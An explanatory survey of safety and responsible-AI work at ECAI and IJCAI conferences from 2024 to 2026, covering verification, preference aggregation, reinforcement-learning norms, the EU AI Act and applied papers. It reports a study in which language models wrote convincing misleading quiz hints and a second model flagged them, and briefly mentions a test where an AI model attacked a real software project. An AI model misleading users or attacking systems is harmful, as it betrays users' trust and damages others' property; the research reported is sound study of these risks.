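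In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann later extended the grouping method for neural policies to systems with probabilistic outcomes.

### Scale and specification

Jain and colleagues' ensembles used settings of at most 30 trees, while a large language model has billions of parameters. Neural controllers are also tiny compared with language models, yet Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that many earlier methods for them cope badly with high-dimensional systems. Better solvers will help with these problems of scale.

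Someone still has to choose what to prove. In the aircraft-parts task, a state counted as unsafe if every storage rack was full. Avoiding such states is a sensible rule for a factory, but proving that a policy follows it doesn't show whether a crane might drop a part on someone. Local robustness has a similar weakness, since it usually limits how much each pixel may change. Rotating a road sign slightly can change many pixels a lot without changing what the sign means. In her slides, Kwiatkowska calls for methods based on meaning instead of pixels. There has been some progress on this, as ECAI's list of accepted papers for 2024 includes one by Korzh and colleagues on certified robustness to "semantic transformations".

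Text is harder still, because adding the word "not" to a question should reverse the answer, so a language model that ignored every small change would get some answers wrong. Nobody has a formula for "harmless" that a solver could check, either. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists defining a system's purpose and checking that the system meets it as separate areas of research. For general-purpose models, defining the purpose seems to be the bigger obstacle.

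Two other Frontiers talks in Bologna addressed cases where a proof before release is impossible or insufficient. According to the abstracts on ECAI 2025's site, Eleonora Giunchiglia favoured building logical requirements into a network's structure and verifying afterwards those that are hard to build in. Franz Wotawa argued that self-driving cars also need monitoring on the road, based on traffic regulations and physical laws.

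Abate's division of labour may be the most useful idea for large models, because a small, reliable program can check a model's proposals however large or opaque the model is. The approach works for any task where someone can write down what to check, which includes much of programming and engineering but not advice to a teenager in distress.

### Whose preferences, and how to combine them

Developers train language models using judgements from people who often disagree, so they need a way to combine those judgements, which is the subject of social choice theory. At ECAI 2024 in Santiago, Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday organised a workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety, one of only three workshops on the conference's list to last two full days.

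Developers first have to decide whose preferences count. A company could ask its paid raters, its customers, the general public or the people most affected by the answers, and each group might produce a different model. Even then, the obvious method, majority voting, can fail. Suppose three people have to decide how a model should respond to questions about dangerous doses of a drug.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
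|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Answer fully | Answer with a warning | Refuse |
| Ben | Answer with a warning | Refuse | Answer fully |
| Chloe | Refuse | Answer fully | Answer with a warning |

Ana and Chloe prefer a full answer to a warning. Chloe thinks people ignore warnings, so if the model answers at all, it might as well answer plainly. Ana and Ben prefer a warning to a refusal, and Ben and Chloe prefer a refusal to a full answer. Whatever the group picks, two of the three would rather have something else. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the result.

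This matters for training because the standard method gives each answer a single score, fitted to people's comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce the cycle, since a full answer would have to score higher than a warning, a warning higher than a refusal, and a refusal higher than a full answer. In this example, the best fit gives all three the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

Majority voting among an odd number of people produces no cycle if everyone places the options on the same scale, here from permissive to strict, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Chloe doesn't fit this pattern because she ranks the middle option last. So how much cycles matter in practice depends on how often real disagreements about AI involve rankings like hers.

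People may also lie about their preferences. Someone who mildly prefers cautious answers could rate every bold answer as terrible to make the model more cautious. According to Kwiatkowska's slides, existing methods of training on human feedback are vulnerable to this. The slides describe an algorithm that limits what people can gain by misreporting and approaches the best policy as the number of people and samples grows.

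Keynotes at later editions took up related questions. Edith Elkind's keynote in Bologna was about choosing several winners so that they represent the voters proportionally, and her abstract mentions "statements about a controversial topic" as possible candidates. In Bremen, according to GI, Barbara Plank argued that researchers should often treat disagreement between people as information instead of averaging it away before training. Both talks bear on what a model should learn from people who disagree, though neither was billed as a safety talk.

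### From values to norms

A combined preference still has to be turned into something a machine can follow. VECOMP, a one-day workshop in Santiago on value engineering and compliance mechanisms, addressed this problem. Its six organisers included Nardine Osman, Luc Steels and Ken Satoh. Compliance starts from an existing rule, such as a legal limit on how long a company may keep personal data, whereas value engineering starts from something much vaguer, such as privacy, and somebody has to work out what it requires in a given case.

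In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a hospital robot gets 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per step, and that a shortcut through a ward full of sleeping patients saves 6 steps. With a penalty of 5 points for entering the ward, the robot still gains by taking the shortcut, but with a penalty of 7 it goes round. The robot follows the norm against disturbing patients only when breaking it would lose more points than it saves. The designer therefore has to set the penalty high enough for every situation the robot may meet, but low enough that the robot still enters when a patient needs urgent help.

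Work on this problem reached the main proceedings in 2025. In the volume edited by Lynce and colleagues, *OFTEN-DEEPRL* by Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues addresses the "on-the-fly" teaching of ethical norms to agents that use deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks). This would help most where designers can't foresee every rule an agent will need, though it would not settle who gets to teach the norms.

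### Manipulation by language models

Some ECAI papers tested general-purpose models directly. Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024) built a quiz modelled on "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?" for *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, a main-track paper at Santiago. Players had to answer 12 questions and could request hints written by Llama 2, a language model. They knew that hints could mislead, but not how often. Requested hints were truthful 62.5% of the time. If a player answered without a hint, the game sometimes displayed "Are you sure about your answer?" and a hint for a different option.

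People played 266 games at a mathematics day attended mainly by high-school students and 48 at a machine-learning conference. They followed 459 of the 1,373 misleading hints (33%), but this figure is hard to interpret because someone guessing at random among four options would pick the suggested wrong answer 25% of the time. It is more telling that players who had already chosen the right answer switched to the wrong one in about 17% of cases after seeing a misleading hint.

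Players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were more likely to trust the next one and less likely to spot a false one. It is reasonable to trust a source that has been right before, but this trust also makes a mostly reliable system dangerous when it is wrong. Age, gender, education and attendance at the machine-learning conference had no significant effect. The paper suggests that we may all be similarly vulnerable, but 48 games is a small sample for concluding that expertise doesn't help.

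In a second experiment, the researchers asked five models to argue for wrong answers, using six prompts and four questions. The models did so convincingly in 44 of 120 attempts. GPT-3.5 complied in 54% of its attempts and Mixtral in 8%. Most of the hints used logical arguments, and fewer than one in five relied on emotion.

Wilczyński and colleagues also proposed a "Manipulation Fuse", a second model that reads the first one's answer and flags misleading text. When also given the original prompt, GPT-4 caught every misleading hint and Mixtral caught 93%, though about a third of their warnings were false alarms. These catch rates probably overstate the models' ability to recognise misleading answers, because several prompts openly asked for a false hint and a model could flag that request without finding anything wrong with the answer. All five models caught substantially fewer misleading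 hints when given only the answer.

These models are now long out of date, and a quiz hint is a very short piece of persuasion. Later research covers whole conversations. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026) measures, among other things, whether a model gradually replaces the user's original view over several turns. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) labelled 1,927 replies that people wrote to manipulative models. About 39% were ordinary and cooperative, with no sign of resistance, and only about 1% directly questioned whether the model was manipulating them.

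### Agents that plan and act

Models can also be persuaded. In his Bologna keynote on trustworthy planning agents, Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill discussed teaching agents to balance "positive and negative persuasion", which roughly means accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones. He also covered calibration. An agent is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

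Both skills matter when several agents work together, because without them one agent's confident mistake can spread to the rest. The FAIRGAME experiments at the same conference also had language models interact, but measured whether they cooperated. Neither skill makes an agent safe more broadly, since even a perfectly calibrated agent can carry out a harmful request.

One of the four Bremen workshops with "safe" or "safety" in their titles was Safe Physical AI, a new two-day meeting on systems that act in the physical world. Its call for papers, *1st IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI*, covered systems ranging from robots and vehicles to medical devices and autonomous weapons. The topics on IJCAI's page for the workshop included all three meanings of safety: formal verification, "alignment" (a word that ECAI's 2024 topic list did not use) and the monitoring of untrusted models. They also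 included safety shields, which block an agent's dangerous actions while it is running. The invited speakers included engineers and the AI ethicist Saskia Nagel.

The public panel "New Directions for Safe AI Agents" was held on 16 August 2026. A linked workshop, SAFER, aimed to produce a roadmap for trustworthy agents, according to IJCAI-ECAI's *Outreach*. Mark Maybury moderated the panel, and the speakers were Wolfgang Wahlster of the German research centre DFKI, Stuart Battersby of Red Hat, Josephine Liu of the computing society ACM and Mihai Christodorescu of Google. GI summarised the message as a need for governance, transparency and collaboration as well as technical work to make agents safe, which few would dispute but which gives developers little to act on.

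A Tech Times headline in GI's list of press coverage, apparently about the same panel, is more specific: "AI Agent Conflicts Need Designed Environments, Not Better Models". David Parkes of Harvard made a similar case in Bremen three days later, arguing in an invited talk on societies of agents that the rules, incentives and institutions around agents matter as much as the agents themselves. This approach extends to today's largest models, because software outside the model, simple enough to verify, can enforce a rule such as "no payment without a person's approval". It offers less protection when the harm comes from what the model tells the person who has to approve.

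## Responsible AI in regulation, conference policy and the PAIS applications conference

### What the AI Act requires now

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, legally requires some of the properties discussed so far, such as transparency and human oversight. It places heavier duties on riskier uses, and the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, but most of its duties apply to them. The third level covers uses that mainly require transparency, such as generating images, and the fourth covers all other uses, which the Act does not regulate. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots.

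Much of this does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties about five weeks before the Bremen conference. The regulation also added the ninth ban.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later |
| Most other rules, including the marking of AI-generated content by new systems | 2 August 2026 |
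| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of content by systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

Some systems will not have to comply by these dates. For example, a recruitment program sold in November 2027 will stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If the program is meant for public authorities, they have until August 2030 to comply.

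The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. The slow progress is not very surprising, since researchers disagree about how to measure properties such as explanation quality.

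The Omnibus changes who may use specially protected personal data to find and correct bias, which matters for the fairness research at AEQUITAS. Checking whether a system makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. The amended version extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, though only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

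### The Commission's officials at ECAI

The Santiago conference, which opened less than three months after the Act entered into force, included a panel on AI regulation in Europe. ECAI 2024's *Panels and Special Sessions* lists three panellists. Kilian Gross headed the unit for AI regulation and compliance at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Beatriz Alvargonzalez Largo was an economic adviser at the Commission, and Clara Neppel worked for IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. They were to compare the Act with laws elsewhere and discuss its effects on innovation, competition and citizens' rights.

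Commission staff held two of the panel's three seats, so the panel was better placed to explain the law than to dispute it. It included nobody from a company that would have to comply, or from a group representing people harmed by AI systems. Microsoft's director of EU government affairs attended the conference for a different panel, on the economic impact of AI.

The nearest equivalent in Bologna appears to have been "The Future of AI in Europe and Beyond", a panel that EurAI organised with CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories. The description in ECAI 2025's *EurAI & CAIRNE Event* mentions "serious questions" about the responsible development and use of AI, then discusses Europe's lag behind the United States and China and uncertainty over when AI systems based on European standards and values will become available. On this view, Europeans will get AI that reflects their values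 only if somebody in Europe builds it. The AI Act takes a different approach, since it also sets conditions for foreign companies that sell in Europe.

The Bremen conference included a session on putting the AI Act into practice. Jeroen Delfos of the Commission stressed the importance of standards, according to GI, and the session encouraged researchers to help write them. It also covered the difficulties facing universities and small companies, which often lack the resources of large technology firms. Delfos told universities that not every use of AI in education is high-risk, so they should work out which provisions apply to them. When the session took place in August 2026, none of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the recommended route to compliance, had been published.

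Delfos also explained Article 14, on human oversight. It requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can monitor it, trace what it did and intervene. The article doesn't require a person at every step of a decision, so a bank's program could refuse loans without a clerk approving each refusal, as long as staff could follow its decisions and overrule or stop it.

This reading has a practical argument in its favour, because someone who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day will probably stop reading them. But the power to intervene helps only if somebody notices the mistake. The person with the best reason to notice a wrong refusal is the applicant, who isn't the one monitoring the system. (Article 14 is itself one of the postponed duties, so nobody has to comply with it before December 2027.)

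### Research ethics and the conference's own rules

The AI Act exempts systems built purely for scientific research, so grant conditions matter more than the Act in the daily work of many people at ECAI. Mihalis Kritikos, who works on research ethics at the European Commission, held a session in Santiago on Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. According to ECAI 2024, the session covered how the Commission reviews the ethics of AI projects and what it expects from applicants. Kritikos was also to present guidelines, then in preparation, on algorithmic bias and on assessing a project's impact on fundamental rights.

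"Ethics by design" means dealing with ethical problems while planning a system instead of after building it. A funder is well placed to require this because it can withhold money before work starts. It has much less influence over how companies later use the published results.

AIEB, a workshop at the same conference, dealt with using behavioural science to put AI ethics into practice. This approach is plausible because people often fail to act on principles they agree with. A developer may believe in testing for bias and still skip the test the night before a deadline. Making the test run automatically might help where rewording the principle wouldn't.

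ECAI also held a panel in 2024 on the policies of AI conferences. Carles Sierra organised it, with Christian Bessiere speaking for IJCAI, Fredrik Heintz for ECAI and Toby Walsh for AAAI, the main American AI conference. The topics included the ethics of scientific communication, the use of new technologies in publishing and ways for conferences to coordinate. Coordination matters because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so if only one conference adopts a strict rule, some of the papers it was meant to stop will appear elsewhere.

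Two years later, the main worry was the number of papers. At a career panel in Bremen, Walsh recalled reading every abstract as IJCAI's programme chair in 2011, which nobody could do in 2026. Anthony Cohn warned about "salami slicing", or splitting one project into as many papers as possible. Michael Thielscher said that language models had reviewed papers poorly compared with people. At the opening ceremony, programme chair Diego Calvanese credited submission limits and the reviewers with keeping up the quality of reviewing. Testing that claim would require comparing reviews across years.

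### General intelligence and present harms

Another Santiago panel, on the next 50 years of AI, discussed whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be the field's goal. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The organiser, Heintz, also asked whether deep learning would be enough to achieve it and whether benchmarks were a good way to drive research. The panellists were Iryna Gurevych, José Hernández-Orallo, Ann Nowé and Walsh.

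AGI is an appealing goal because one system that could do almost anything would help with almost every other problem. Part of the case against it is that specifying what a general-purpose system must never do is difficult. A researcher who cares most about guarantees therefore has a reason to prefer many narrow systems, even if general ones would be more useful.

David Parkes built his 2026 award lecture in Bremen around the question of what comes next if we assume "that we can build generally intelligent agents". This was a premise rather than a forecast, but it moved the discussion from whether to build such agents to how to live with them.

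Walsh, who teaches at UNSW Sydney, gave a public lecture, "The AI Race", to a full house of 150 in Bremen's parliament building on 17 August 2026. It began with good uses of AI, including the discovery of the antibiotic Halicin and phone apps that spot dangerous currents at beaches. According to GI's summary, Walsh then argued that the main threats come from the irresponsible conduct of big technology companies today, not from superintelligent systems going rogue. Walsh's examples were using creative works without consent, profiting from AI-generated scam advertisements, and rushing chatbots to market, sometimes with tragic effects on young people's mental health. Walsh also blamed politicians for listening to industry lobbyists over independent experts, and warned against repeating the mistakes of social media.

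There are good reasons for this ordering. The harms Walsh listed have identifiable victims and identifiable companies behind them, and legislators can act on them without first settling what a future system might do. Parliaments also have limited attention, and one that spends a year debating superintelligence may not address chatbots for children.

We can learn little about the size of the danger from rogue AI systems from the harm companies are causing now. Concern about rogue systems also no longer depends on science fiction. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which an AI model had attacked a real software project. A much more capable system that behaved this way might do irreversible damage.

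The disagreement matters most when choosing a remedy. Walsh wants accountability, which works well when harm comes in many separate cases, since each lawsuit or fine gives companies a reason to prevent the next one. But if the first case is a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to sue, or no sum that would cover the loss, so people who fear that outcome want proof of safety before release. Both camps object to companies rushing to release systems, and independent testing before release would help with unsafe chatbots as well as uncontrolled agents.

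### EurAI's own positions

None of these views is EurAI's. Gross and Delfos spoke as Commission officials, and Walsh gave a personal argument that overlapped with a forthcoming book. EurAI seems to have said very little about AI risk or regulation. Its objectives don't mention either, and its *News* page covers awards, travel grants, calls for bids and sponsored conferences, including one on explainable AI.

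EurAI's closest thing to a policy document is a joint research, innovation and deployment agenda for the European partnership on AI, data and robotics. CLAIRE's *Important Documents*, a page of the network now called CAIRNE, lists EurAI as one of the five organisations behind it. The page also lists responses to the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and to its proposal for the AI Act, but does not name EurAI beside them. The description of the Bologna panel, which EurAI co-organised, comes closest to a public statement of EurAI's concerns, though an event description is not binding.

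EurAI has reasons for this reticence. It is a federation of 26 societies whose members presumably disagree about regulation, and a neutral host can invite both an official and that official's critics. However, if Walsh is right that politicians hear too much from industry and too little from independent experts, EurAI is one of the few bodies that could help correct this, because it represents AI researchers across Europe.

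### PAIS and the people its systems affect

One would expect PAIS, the applications conference held alongside ECAI, to include evidence of how AI affects people in practice. It is much smaller and less selective than the main track. It accepted 35 of 71 papers (49%) in 2024, according to the proceedings, *27th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI 2024)*. In 2025 it accepted 45% of 82 papers, according to Lynce and colleagues, which matches the 37 titles on ECAI 2025's list of accepted papers.

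In its *Call for PAIS Papers*, ECAI 2025 announced a focus on law, mobility and the environment, and asked for papers that "evaluate the values and issues of current AI solutions". It welcomed papers on both deployed applications, which had been in production use for some time, and emerging ones, which could still be in laboratory tests or simulations. Reviewing was single-blind (reviewers knew who the authors were) because a paper about a system in use often can't avoid revealing whose system it is.

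The review criteria were relevance, significance, impact, technical quality, presentation and the maturity of the application. "Impact" could cover effects on workers and users, but the call contained no request to measure them. Papers on deployed systems were expected to highlight benefits and describe lessons learned, and the call contained nothing specific about harms.

The theme seems to have had a limited effect on what people submitted. Several papers concern the environment, including ones on drought stress, gas turbine emissions and litter detection, and a few concern traffic, crowds or drones. None of the 37 titles is plainly about law. Many are about manufacturing, and others are about fashion images, rugby and advertising on eBay. One of the organisers sent the call, *PAIS 2025* (Vallati, 2025), to a mailing list on 27 March, 40 days before the paper deadline. If most authors first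 heard of the theme then, they had time to write up an existing project but not to start a new one.

The outstanding paper award went to Roveda, Maccarini and colleagues for a system that sorts parcels in a warehouse. According to the abstract, which AIhub reproduces, the sorter is a grid of actuators, each with two possible actions. Even a 4-by-4 grid has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible combinations of actions at any moment. Existing products usually rely on fixed, simplified rules, which can handle only a limited number of parcel types and situations.

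The researchers used reinforcement learning instead, in four steps:

1. They built a simulation of an existing sorting module made by the company SAIET Engineering, including collisions between parcels.
2. They trained a policy in the simulation with a method called proximal policy optimisation, which keeps each change to the policy small.
3. They varied the number, size and entry positions of the parcels at random, so that the policy could not simply memorise a few arrangements.
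4. They installed the trained policy on the real module, where cameras and an image-recognition program called YOLO tracked the parcels and told the policy where they were.

The system correctly sorted 96.5% of parcels of types used in training and 94% of parcels of new types. The small drop is impressive, since a policy trained in simulation often does much worse in the real world. But errors still rise from 35 to 60 per 1,000 parcels, and somebody presumably has to find and move those parcels by hand.

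The abstract gives workers' health as a reason for the project, since sorting parcels by hand can cause muscle and joint injuries, but the results it reports are about accuracy. Showing a benefit to workers would mean comparing injuries, or at least the number of parcels each person lifts in a shift, before and after the machine arrived. It would also mean finding out what happened to the people who used to do the sorting, as the aim was to automate it fully. The AI Act probably wouldn't require any of this, because under the amended definition a system meant only for automation or better performance is not a safety component, so it would not be high-risk on that ground.

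"Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation", by Leigh and colleagues, has a clearer connection to the law. Workforce optimisation typically means deciding who does which job and when, and the Commission lists tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses. Whether a particular scheduling program falls under the rules will depend on its details. If it does, its provider will have to meet the transparency and oversight duties from December 2027, and explanations could help with both. The title mentions explanations but no measured effect on the workforce. An obvious test would be whether workers who received an explanation were better able to spot and challenge an unfair schedule.

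Russo and colleagues took a different approach to safety in a paper on matching reports to entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. One accident can produce dozens of news stories, which may look like separate accidents if nobody links them. Linking too many stories may also make separate failures look like one. Good matching would make the database more reliable for regulators and researchers. The people affected by the failures would benefit only indirectly, if someone used the database to prevent further failures, and that benefit would be very hard to measure.

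Two health papers came closest to measuring effects on people. The title of "Beyond Listenership: AI-Targeted Calls Drive Measurable Improvements in Maternal Health", by Dasgupta and colleagues, distinguishes women's use of the service, measured by whether they listen to the calls, from improvements in their health. The parcel abstract doesn't make this kind of distinction. Rago and colleagues studied how the content and format of explanations affect users' comprehension and trust in healthcare. Comprehension is worth measuring, but more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

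Only these two of the 37 titles mention an effect on the people a system serves. Titles are weak evidence, since some of the other papers may well report such effects in the text. But an author who had shown that a system reduced injuries or saved lives would have strong reason to put it in the title.

PAIS does not appear to have run in 2026. It is not among the five special tracks and six co-located events listed on IJCAI-ECAI 2026's home page, and GI's breakdown of the papers accepted in Bremen doesn't include it either. Some application papers probably went to the special tracks, whose subjects included health, robotics and social good. Bremen also had an Industry Day, where DeepL, T-Systems and SAP presented their products and local start-ups brought problems for researchers to help solve.
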